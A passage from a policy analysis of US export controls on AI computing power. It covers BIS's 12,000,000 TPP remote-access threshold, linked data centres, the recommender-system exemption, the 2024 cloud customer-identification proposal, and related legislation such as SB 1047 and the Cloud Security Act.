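### How much hardware 12,000,000 TPP represents

BIS did not say how many machines its threshold equals. The table uses the National Law Review's estimates for each product and adds the number of units that would have fit within the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26,900,000 TPP.

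| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Most units within 26,900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1,699 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1,285 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 747 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 498 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 | 10 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 | 6 |

For an operator that rents out whole eight-GPU H100 servers, the line falls between the ninety-fourth server and the ninety-fifth.

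WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is inexact because each recipient got a new allowance every calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A buyer that used its full allowance for three years could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s. The new threshold limits the capacity that restricted companies can use at one time, no matter how many years the operator took to buy the chips.

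The two numbers also apply to different companies. The Diffusion Rule's allowance counted the chips a buyer received, regardless of who its customers were, while the November threshold counts only capacity supplied to restricted companies. An operator in Kuala Lumpur with only Malaysian customers stays below the November threshold no matter how many chips it has.

The 10-megawatt warning sign in BIS's May 2025 guidance applied to the size of the whole site. The Malaysian cluster of 16,000 H100s needs about 20 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site could hold around 8,000 H100s, with about 127 million TPP. That is more than ten times the new threshold, which corresponds to a little under one megawatt of H100s. Exporters can estimate a site's power supply from outside more easily than they can learn who rents its machines, so a megawatt figure was a useful prompt to ask questions. It could not show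 how much of the site a Chinese company was using.

### What a cluster at the threshold can train

Because TPP includes the bit length, dividing the threshold by 16 gives the peak speed on 16-bit numbers, and the calculation comes out nearly the same for 758 H100s as for 334 B200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at peak

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in practice

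10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years

A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds and so yields 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 40% of peak speed, a single well-connected cluster and no stoppages. Using 8-bit numbers throughout could roughly double the result, and very good engineering might raise the 40% to 50% or 60%. With both improvements, a 90-day run would still perform only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, a fourteenth of 10²⁶.

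The largest runs have since exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. On the same assumptions, completing a run of that size in 90 days would take more than 160,000 H100s. The largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger, but developers now seldom publish their totals, so outsiders infer them from chip counts and training times.

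Smaller jobs give a better idea of what the threshold allows:

| Job | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A biology model at Order 14110's reporting line | 10²³ operations | 4 days |
| The extra training that produced DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| GPT-4 (2023), as Epoch AI estimates it | 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.2 years |
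| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 4 years |
| Grok 4 (2025), as Epoch AI estimates it | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 53 years |

Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models may be dangerous at a much smaller size. The two DeepSeek figures come from the Chinese company's own reports. They exclude failed attempts and earlier experiments, so a newcomer would need considerably more than five months to develop something like DeepSeek-V3. The company used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

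The cluster could also serve many users. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its whole public service, which had briefly been among the most popular in the world, ran on an average of about 1,800 H800s. A cluster just over the threshold would have supplied two-fifths of that capacity.

### Whether the threshold is too low

If BIS had wanted only to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips, it could have set a much higher threshold. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an estimate of the rule's effects, counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training and describes the threshold as "a very small cluster's worth of compute". The known rentals are far larger. ChinaTalk mentions a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, which Oracle cancelled in early November. A threshold ten times as high would still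 have covered a lease of that size. ChinaTalk also finds that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

Developers would respond to a higher threshold by dividing their orders. To rent 16,000 H100s in blocks that each stay within 12,000,000 TPP, a developer would need 22 separate data centres. At 26,900,000 TPP it would need ten, and at 120,000,000 only three. Dividing an order among 22 operators means signing 22 contracts, and any of the operators might ask who the customer is. The chips would also be scattered, which makes them harder to use for one training run.

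Fine-tuning and inference are a stronger reason for a low threshold, since BIS is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. A Chinese company can train a model at home, or download a published one, and then rent capacity abroad to adapt and run it. Judging by the DeepSeek figures, a few hundred chips appear to be enough for much of this. ChinaTalk also notes that even a developer that copies or steals an American model needs computing power to offer it to many users, and that the threshold is low enough to cover large services of this kind.

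However, the threshold affects almost every data centre built for AI. Chinese customers would exceed it with 4.7% of the chips in the Malaysian cluster, and with less than 1% at a site with 100,000 H100s. Since nearly any AI site could supply five racks to Chinese companies, a chip exporter has to ask about customers almost everywhere, including at sites that turn out to have no Chinese customers. Much of the capacity above the threshold is also used for ordinary work. A Chinese bank running a customer assistant may need 1,000 H100s, and so may a drug company simulating proteins.

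SIA (2025), the American chip makers' trade association, made a similar complaint about the earlier Diffusion Rule. It rejected as "simply incorrect" BIS's assurance that the rule would address only the starkest risks at the frontier. SIA was objecting to a worldwide licence requirement that affected many more buyers than the November control does, so its comments are weak evidence about the new threshold. Even so, the new control is meant to target the frontier, and its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP reaches further below the frontier than the earlier 26,900,000 did.

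The threshold is meant to exempt smaller transactions, but it may not do so in practice. According to Leon, chip sellers have told cloud companies that they cannot buy GPUs if any share of the computing power goes to Chinese clients. Sellers have good reason to be this strict, because they can check a promise of no Chinese customers more easily than a promise of fewer than 758 H100s' worth, and they risk penalties if the operator miscounts. If most sellers behave this way, raising the threshold would give Chinese customers little relief unless BIS also made it safe for sellers to rely on an operator's count.

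BIS could reduce the burden on ordinary business by counting time as well as capacity. For example, it might require a licence for 12,000,000 TPP only if the customer has it for more than 30 days in a year, and set a higher threshold for shorter use. Operators already meter use for billing. The change would spare short scientific jobs and product tests, while a service that runs all year would still need a licence. It would also spare an eight-day job like the extra training behind DeepSeek-R1, so BIS would have to weigh the risk from such training against the burden of licensing short rentals.

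### When several data centres count as one

BIS adds together the capacity that restricted companies use at "linked data centers", because a threshold for each building would be easy to avoid. Linked data centers are those whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose an operator has six sites in Malaysia and Indonesia and rents 200 H100s at each site to Chinese companies. Each site supplies about 3.2 million TPP, well below the threshold. If one scheduling program assigns jobs to whichever site has free machines, and the sites keep copies of the same data, they are probably linked and together supply about 19 million TPP. If the sites share only a billing system and a brand, they are probably separate.

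Many clouds fall between those two cases. An operator may copy customers' files to a second site as a backup while running every job at the first. Because the definition joins its three elements with "and", replication alone should not link the sites. But large clouds commonly offer all three functions and let each customer choose whether to use them. BIS has not made clear whether it looks at what the network can do or at what the restricted customers actually do with it. If it looks at what the network can do, most of a large cloud's regions, on several continents, could count as one data centre.

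Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) concludes that operators may not be able to assess each facility on its own. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. An operator that puts all its Chinese customers on 700 H100s at one site, unconnected to its other sites, can fairly easily show that it is below the threshold.

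The definition fits inference less well than training, because copies of a finished model can run in unconnected data centres. A Beijing company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of five such data centres and run a service on 3,500 chips without any operator exceeding the threshold.

Training may also come to depend less on fast connections between sites. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only once every few hundred steps. It worked on small models, and developers have since extended it to larger ones. A customer that used such a method across five operators would be connecting the sites through its own software. It is unclear whether that would make the sites "linked", and none of the operators could be expected to know about the connection.

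### The exemption for recommender systems

Online retailers and video platforms use large numbers of advanced GPUs to recommend products or clips to each person, so a threshold based only on chip count would cover them along with AI developers. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that these systems base their suggestions on past purchases, search history and demographics. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because, in its view, they "do not pose the same national security threat".

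That reasoning holds for weapons and cyberattacks, because a model that predicts whether a shopper will buy shoes would do little to help someone design a missile or break into a network. It is less convincing for "weaponized disinformation", another danger named in BIS's preamble, because a social network's recommender determines which posts people see. BIS may have judged that danger too small, or too loosely connected to where the chips are located, to justify requiring a licence.

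The exemption is narrower than some accounts suggest, because a social network could not rely on it for a chatbot. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, for example, describes it as covering chips used for social media and other commercial purposes.

Technical change has made ranking harder to distinguish from generating. OneRec, a recommender that the Chinese video company Kuaishou published in 2025, works much like a language model but produces a sequence of codes for existing videos. According to WilmerHale, the definition excludes systems that generate new content. On that wording, OneRec could qualify for the exemption because it only selects existing videos. Legal 500 instead says the exemption does not extend to systems "incorporating generative models", which would probably exclude OneRec. The wording about new content seems the better guide because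 it follows BIS's reason for the exemption, but BIS should confirm it.

Customers with mixed uses are another problem. If a Beijing retailer rents 2,000 H100s for ranking and 300 for a chatbot, the chatbot's chips have only about 4.7 million TPP. The retailer needs no licence if BIS counts only those chips, but it is far over the threshold if running a chatbot ends the exemption for the ranking chips too. Excluding the ranking chips would be easier to defend if they were in a separate cluster.

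A lot of capacity may depend on how BIS applies these words. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models, and it can use the same GPUs for both. Chris McGuire, quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that applying the words broadly could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

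### Why a fixed number ages

As chips become faster, fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. It takes 758 H100s, which went on sale in 2022, but only 223 B300s. Five GB200 racks or four GB300 racks also reach it. If each of the next two generations brings the same 50% increase, two racks will be enough, and companies with quite modest needs will require licences.

The amount of training that a given score represents also changes as new chips come out. BIS's formula scores each chip at whichever bit length gives the highest result. The B300 scores 54,000 because of its speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly for inference, but it is about as fast as the B200 on 16-bit numbers. If a group of B300s and a group of B200s both just reach the threshold, the B300s can therefore do only about two-thirds as much 16-bit training.

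Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a given cluster do more. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued for two years, a 90-day run at the threshold would achieve what now takes about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. The eight-month figure is uncertain, and Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past improvement appears only in very large training runs. If so, a small cluster would gain less.

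Thresholds based on operations have also become dated. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 10²⁶ operations as the frontier that the Diffusion Rule was meant to keep many countries from reaching, ten times the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Within months of the rule's publication, Grok 4 had been trained with well over 10²⁶ operations.

Order 14110 dealt with this problem by telling the Commerce Department to revise its technical conditions as necessary. BIS can also change the November figure fairly quickly. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for public comment.

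Whether BIS should raise or lower the threshold depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers a fixed distance behind the American frontier, BIS could raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If the aim is to deny them a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach that capability. However, as chips get faster, a lower threshold would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

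## Writing identity checks and reporting duties

A threshold works only if someone knows who is using the chips and has to tell the government. The most detailed American draft of such duties is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on 29 January 2024. It would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, report foreigners who train large AI models, and close accounts that the Commerce Secretary decides to bar. None of these duties has taken effect.

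### What became of the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department accepted comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. As of April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, showed no later step. In May 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed, although its copy of the text dated from March 2025. The proposal was therefore probably still pending in December 2026, almost three years after publication.

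The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not withdraw the proposal, and the draft's formal list of legal authorities does not mention that order. The list includes the emergency-powers statutes, Order 13984, and Order 13873, which was issued in 2019 and covers foreign technology in American supply chains. The department could therefore finalise the identity checks without changing the list. The training reports have a weaker legal basis, because the preamble derives them from the revoked order.

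### From banks to cloud providers

Rules that followed the Patriot Act of 2001 require American banks to verify their customers' identities. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. They argued that a rental is easier to control than an exported chip, because the provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. Their scheme would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust as technology changed, so providers would not have to check ordinary customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

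The 2024 proposal adopted the banks' methods without that targeting. Its central standard, that a provider must "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", comes almost word for word from the banking rules and applies to every foreign account. A student in Jakarta who rents a small server for five dollars a month would go through the same basic procedure as a developer that rents 16,000 H100s.

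### Identifying the customer and its owners

Each US provider would need a written customer identification programme suited to its size, products and risks. According to the preamble, a US provider's foreign subsidiary is not a provider, but this is not in the draft text.

The provider must first find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rule does not cover the account. The provider must use "reasonable due diligence" to check a customer's claim to be a US person, so it has to ask US customers some questions too. The draft text requires providers to collect the basic information only from prospective foreign customers, but under the preamble they would collect it from all prospective customers.

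Under the draft, a foreign customer must give its name, address, email address and telephone number, the places where it will use the service, and its means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. A company must also state its principal place of business, the jurisdiction under whose law it exists, and the names of its beneficial owners. The provider must record the IP addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login. The draft requires all of this "prior to opening an Account", but a provider cannot record logins to an account before it exists.

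The department left out national identity numbers because earlier comments had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. The proposal also does not require providers to ask about things that matter more for AI: what the customer wants the machines for, how many it expects to use, and whether it is buying for somebody else. It was meant to help investigators find out who carried out an attack, and a name and a payment record may be enough for that.

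To verify these details, the provider may examine documents, use other methods such as a commercial database, or do both. The draft does not specify which documents are acceptable. The provider must verify the beneficial owners as well as the account holder. This is harder for a company than for a person because many countries' ownership registers are incomplete or closed to the public, and the provider will often have to rely on the customer's own statement. It must seek further information about the people behind a company only if the ordinary checks fail or raise doubts, so a shell company with consistent papers could pass.

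### When verification fails

The programme must state when the provider will refuse to open an account, when it will close one, and how a legitimate customer can correct a mistake. It must also set the terms on which a customer may use an account while the provider is still checking their identity, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Allowing this early access seems to conflict with another paragraph, which requires the provider to verify customers before it opens the account. The department asked for comments on whether to allow it.

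Giving customers access before their identity is verified poses a minor risk with a small server but a large one with a training cluster. At 40% of peak speed, 16,000 H100s perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in two weeks, a fifth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A final rule could let customers start with small servers while the provider checks their identity, but require the provider to withhold large clusters until the check is finished.

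### Records, certification and inspection

The provider must keep the identifying information, a copy or description of any document it relied on, the results of its other checks, and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. It must keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Banks keep comparable identity records for five years. The retention clause names only US providers, although foreign resellers must create the same records. Read literally, the clause either sets no minimum period for the resellers' records or requires the US provider to keep files it may never have received.

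Customers' names would normally stay with the provider. Each year the provider would send the Commerce Department a certification form describing its verification methods, its tools for detecting malicious activity and large training runs, its foreign business and its resellers. The form would also give the number of foreign accounts that remain unverified, when each one opened, and when the provider will close it if the checks fail. The provider would have to attest that it has updated its programme for new services and new threats. A new provider would have to file the form before it served its first foreign customer.

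The department could inspect a written programme on ten days' notice, request an audit and set a deadline for correcting faults. It could also review particular transactions under the supply-chain rules based on Order 13873. Those rules do not depend on the revoked order, so the department could use them to intervene in an AI rental, but officials would have to show the kind of foreign-technology risk the rules cover.

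### The exemption for abuse-prevention programmes

A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks by persuading the Secretary that it already prevents abuse well. It would need an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", with procedures to list warning signs of malicious activity, detect them and respond, for example by suspending an account or calling the police. A board or senior manager would have to approve the programme. The Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland-security and intelligence chiefs before granting the exemption, and could revoke it at any time.

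This is a sensible trade for cybercrime, because a criminal with a stolen passport can pass an identity check, but a provider that watches for attacks may catch him whatever name he uses. However, the Secretary would also consider whether the provider joined an industry data-sharing group and voluntarily gave investigators forensic information. The draft limits that cooperation to what other law allows, but it still gives companies a commercial reason to hand over data that investigators might otherwise need a court order to obtain.

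The exemption makes less sense for AI training. A Beijing developer that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a language model shows no sign of malicious cyber activity. The department seems to have recognised this, because an exempt provider would still have to report large training runs. Those reports would require the customer's identity and beneficial owners, so the provider would have to keep some of the identity checks it was exempt from.

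### Reporting a foreign training run

A US provider would have to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that results or could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The duty would apply when the provider has "knowledge" as the export regulations define it. Providers could not be confident which transactions to report until the department published its technical conditions for a "large" model.

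The Bureau of Industry and Security gives four examples of reportable transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them for such training. In the third, an American company training a model for a foreign client realises partway through that the model will be more capable than planned, and the transaction becomes reportable at that point. In the last, a company trains a model on machines in somebody else's building, and the company doing the training files the report.

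The provider has 15 calendar days to file a report, counted from the transaction or from learning of it. A foreign reseller has 15 days to report to its US provider, which must pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict. Suppose a Malaysian reseller signs a contract on 1 March and learns on 10 April that the customer is training a qualifying model. The reseller's report is due on 25 April, but the US provider's deadline passed on 31 March. The department should count the provider's time from the day the provider receives the reseller's report.

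The report repeats the identifying information and adds the ultimate beneficial owner. It also covers the training itself:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- the measures that protect the model's weights
- any theft of weights or similar security failure in the past four years.

A provider that rents out bare machines can supply the chip type from its own records. It would have to ask the customer for most of the other information in the report, and the draft does not specify what happens if the customer refuses. The provider does not have to report the model's purpose, training data or safety tests.

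The provider could also file a report and continue with the rental without waiting for permission, and the developer could finish its model while officials were reading the report. The November 2026 rule, by contrast, requires a licence before the chips go to a restricted use. The reports would still be useful for sites that rule does not cover, such as a data centre in Texas, because officials would at least learn which foreign developers were training there.

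### Barring a person or a country

Order 13984 also authorises two "special measures", modelled on powers that the Treasury uses against foreign banks suspected of money laundering. The first lets the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using US infrastructure for malicious cyber activity, or of reselling it to people who do. The second extends this power to foreign persons anywhere in a country where a significant number of people use or resell US services for such activity.

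Before choosing a measure, the Secretary must consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business, the competitive disadvantage to US providers, and the effects on security and foreign policy. If the measure concerns a country, the evidence includes whether that country has a legal-assistance treaty with the United States and how well the treaty has worked. The Secretary then issues an unclassified explanation, and the measure lasts up to a year unless renewed.

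The draft contradicts itself about when a measure begins. In the preamble, it takes effect 30 days after publication. One paragraph of the draft text imposes it as soon as the Secretary issues the determination, and another gives providers 180 days to comply. A six-month delay would defeat the purpose because a hacker could move to another cloud in an afternoon, but a hospital caught by a country-wide ban would need that long to move its records.

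Neither measure is suited to controlling frontier training. The proposal defines malicious cyber activity as an attempt to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or their data. Training a model is not such an attempt, even if someone could later use the model for one. Training a powerful chatbot would therefore not give the Secretary grounds to bar a developer, though running a hacking campaign would.

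### The department's estimate of costs

The department estimated the annual cost at $270,672 to $171.7 million, for 25 to 1,837 firms. The range is wide because the department did not know how many telecommunications resellers also sell cloud services, though it acknowledged that most probably do not.

The cost estimates assume that checking one new account takes a manager 20 minutes and costs about $39. The low estimate multiplies this by 100 new accounts a year at each of 20 firms, or 2,000 new foreign accounts a year for the whole American cloud industry. One large provider probably opens more than that in a few days. The high estimate uses 1.8 million accounts but spreads them evenly among firms, most of which aren't in the cloud business.

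Neither calculation resembles the real market, which the department describes as dominated by four large providers. If one of them opened a million foreign accounts a year, the checks alone would cost it $39 million at the department's rate, though a large company would automate most of the checks. The estimate also leaves out foreign resellers' costs and existing accounts, which the preamble says the programme would cover. The department did not quantify the benefits.

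A rule limited to large AI customers would be far cheaper. Even at $20,000 per customer, thoroughly investigating 500 of them would cost $10 million, which providers could easily recover from contracts with customers that large.

### Objections and replies

Business groups disputed whether identity checks would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly, especially for small firms, and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale". It urged the government to revise or rescind Order 13984 and encourage good security practices instead. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. Some of the 21 comments the department received on an earlier notice, in 2021, said that skilled attackers know how to get past identity checks.

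The department responded by letting providers design checks around their own risks and by offering the exemption. That reduces the burden but is not evidence that the checks stop attackers. The objection applies less to large AI rentals. A hacker can discard a false identity after a week, but a developer that needs thousands of GPUs for months has to negotiate a contract, pay tens of millions of dollars and deal with the provider's engineers. The developer can still hide behind a shell company, but the provider has more time and more reason to investigate.

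Other commenters in 2021 warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. The department replied that it had tried to keep costs down, and it would require the Secretary to weigh competitive harm before imposing a special measure. Neither step helps a provider whose customer in Paris doesn't want to give its owners' names to an American company. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks despite their limits, but advised BIS to hold back the AI provisions until allies had agreed to matching rules. BSA, a software trade association, asked the department to define the scope of the foreign reporting duties, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

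The risk of customers leaving has since changed for the largest Chinese AI developers. When Feldgoise and Dohmen wrote, a Beijing company could avoid the reports by leaving an American cloud for a Malaysian one with the same Nvidia chips. Since November 2026, the Malaysian operator has needed a licence to serve that company above the threshold. Developers from most other countries can still switch without going through any American check.

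Privacy raises harder legal problems. The department was too quick to say that the information it wanted was either unprotected by European data protection law or covered by an exemption. The law plainly protects a person's name and home address, and often internet addresses. It lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from European or member-state law, so an American regulation does not qualify. A provider would need another ground, such as its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and European regulators might not accept that for routine logs of every login.

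The training report also raises a problem under American law because it names a customer and lists its contact details and logins. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store or process data for the public to give customer records to the government without legal process, the customer's consent or another exception. The annual certification largely avoids this problem because it reports procedures and totals. A final rule could require providers to obtain each large customer's consent in the contract. This would be simple for a negotiated lease, but consent would be much less voluntary for a customer who clicks through standard terms.

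The checks would also end anonymous hosting for foreigners. A Belarusian journalist with a website on an American server would have to give the provider a name and address and trust it to keep that information from the Belarusian authorities. The draft requires encryption or other safeguards and limits staff access, but the records would still be worth stealing. Egan and Heim's approach of checking only very large customers would exempt the journalist.

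### What a provider can observe without reading customer data

The training report also made cloud companies and their customers uneasy because a provider might seem to need access to a customer's code and data to know that it is training a large model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and seven colleagues, proposes that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers' activities and enforce rules. It argues that providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell roughly what kind of work a customer is doing and how much computing power it has used.

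| What the provider can measure | What it suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented, and for how long | The most operations the customer could have performed | How hard the chips worked, and on how many models |
| Network links between the machines | Whether the machines could train one large model | Whether they did |
| Traffic among the machines | Regular bursts suggest training | Some scientific simulations look similar |
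| Traffic with the outside world | Many small requests suggest a public service | A model that generates training data may have no outside users |
| Size and timing of stored files | Large files saved at intervals suggest training | What the files contain |
| Electricity use | How busy the chips are | Which calculations they perform |

Llama 3.1 shows how distinctive training can look. In its main phase, Meta fed the model up to 16 million tokens, or fragments of text, at each step. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

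6 × 405 billion weights × 16 million tokens = 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per step

A cluster of 16,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performs 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so each training step takes about six seconds. The machines exchange results at the end of each step, so an operator that recorded only traffic volume would see a pulse across the whole cluster about every six seconds for ten weeks. It would also see the developer save the model's state at intervals, in sets of files totalling roughly five terabytes. A chatbot service on the same chips would produce no such pulse, because its servers would mostly work in small, separate groups.

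The evidence is weaker than it was in early 2024. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which can make a training run look like a service with no users. A customer could also add dummy traffic or vary its timing to hide the pattern. A provider that rents out bare machines sees less than one that manages the software, but it usually still runs the network switches and meters the power.

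Even metadata can be commercially sensitive. Several of the largest cloud companies develop AI models themselves, and knowing how many chips a rival uses, how large its saved files are and when it trains would help them guess what the rival is about to release. A rule that requires monitoring should therefore keep the results away from the provider's AI staff.

Billing records may be enough for a provider to decide whether to report a customer. At peak speed, an H100 takes about 28 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations on 16-bit numbers, or about 14 million on 8-bit numbers. A provider could ask every customer that reserves more than 14 million H100-hours whether it plans to train a large model, and report those that say yes or won't answer. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, such a reservation would cost more than $28 million, so the provider would need to ask few customers. It could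 then check doubtful answers against traffic patterns. A developer could still avoid the question by dividing its work among several providers.

### SB 1047, S. 5616 and the Cloud Security Act

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, came closer to the targeted scheme that Egan and Heim had in mind. It would have required operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second to check customers who used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Initially, this meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The checks would have been the same for domestic and foreign customers.

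The operator would have had to identify such a customer, record its payment details and business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale, keep its records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running. The 2024 federal proposal does not require operators to record a business purpose or have a shutdown capability.

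SB 1047's two computing thresholds would have left a gap. A cluster of 16,000 H100s running at 40% of peak could reach the covered-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about six months, but its capacity on 16-bit numbers is only about a sixth of the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. Its operator would have had no duties, even if a customer trained a covered model there. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill's reliance on the size and cost of models and did not single out the cluster clause. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, has no equivalent clause for cloud operators.

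S. 5616, the Senate bill of December 2024, would have written customer checks into law, so no later president could have revoked them by order. It also had the practical advantage of putting cloud providers and chip sellers under one office, which could have compared a chip seller's record that a data centre bought 16,000 GPUs with the cloud operator's records of who rents them. But the same office would have reviewed the most powerful models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, which tied a fairly modest identity rule to a much more controversial one.

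A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed on 26 June 2026. The Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) presents it as a response to China's ability to rent restricted chips through American cloud companies. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) says the bill would give providers tools to "flag suspicious behavior and report misuse", which suggests that reporting would be voluntary. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* quotes Representative John Moolenaar as saying the bill "will require" providers to verify their users' identities. Both descriptions could be accurate if the bill makes identity checks compulsory and leaves reporting voluntary.

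Such a division would have some merit. Providers could report what they found suspicious without having to predict whether a rental "could result" in a large model, and officials would not have to sort through reports that companies filed only to protect themselves. Since Moolenaar also speaks of Chinese access to data centres in the United States, the bill might bring some oversight to sites that the November rule leaves out. But a provider with a $500 million Chinese contract has a financial reason to overlook suspicious activity, and one that does report its customer may lose the business to a competitor that does not. Congress could reduce that problem by making reports compulsory above a fixed number of chip-hours and voluntary below it. Whether reporting is compulsory or voluntary, the bill should state that it does not breach the Stored Communications Act.

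## Licensing foreign data centres under the November 2026 rule

The identity checks the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now gets some of the same information through chip sales. Under § 744.24 of the export regulations, a company that supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre must find out who rents computing power there to know whether it needs a licence. The data centre's operator also has duties once the chips arrive.

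Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, has 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips. At 36,000 TPP each, their aggregate TPP is 144 million. Since 2025 the operator has rented 800 of them (28.8 million TPP) to a firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. Local companies rent the rest. The operator is a Malaysian company with no foreign parent, and it now wants to buy another 1,000 B200s for a bank in Kuala Lumpur.

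### Which shipments need a licence

The seller starts with the product's classification. Section 744.24 applies to the chips in ECCN 3A090, the computers in 4A090, products in the related ".z" paragraphs, and associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes one exclusion, high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c). B200s and the servers that contain them are clearly covered.

The next test concerns the site. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide" restricted companies with access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The threshold applies to all the computing power the data centre provides to those companies, so the size and purpose of the shipment make no difference. The Johor site already supplies 28.8 million TPP to the Shenzhen group's firm, so the 1,000 new chips need a licence even though a Malaysian bank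 will use all of them.

Under the same wording, the seller would need a licence to send a single replacement B200 after a breakdown. BIS may not have intended that, but according to the National Law Review, § 744.24 allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, so the seller cannot rely on the exception that often covers spare parts.

American export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, a principle known as de minimis. Holland & Knight explains that Note 2 to § 744.24(a)(1) removes this exemption for anyone with reason to know of the restricted use "at any point in the chain" of development, production or use. A server maker in Taiwan that builds B200s into its own machines must therefore carry out the same checks as an American exporter.

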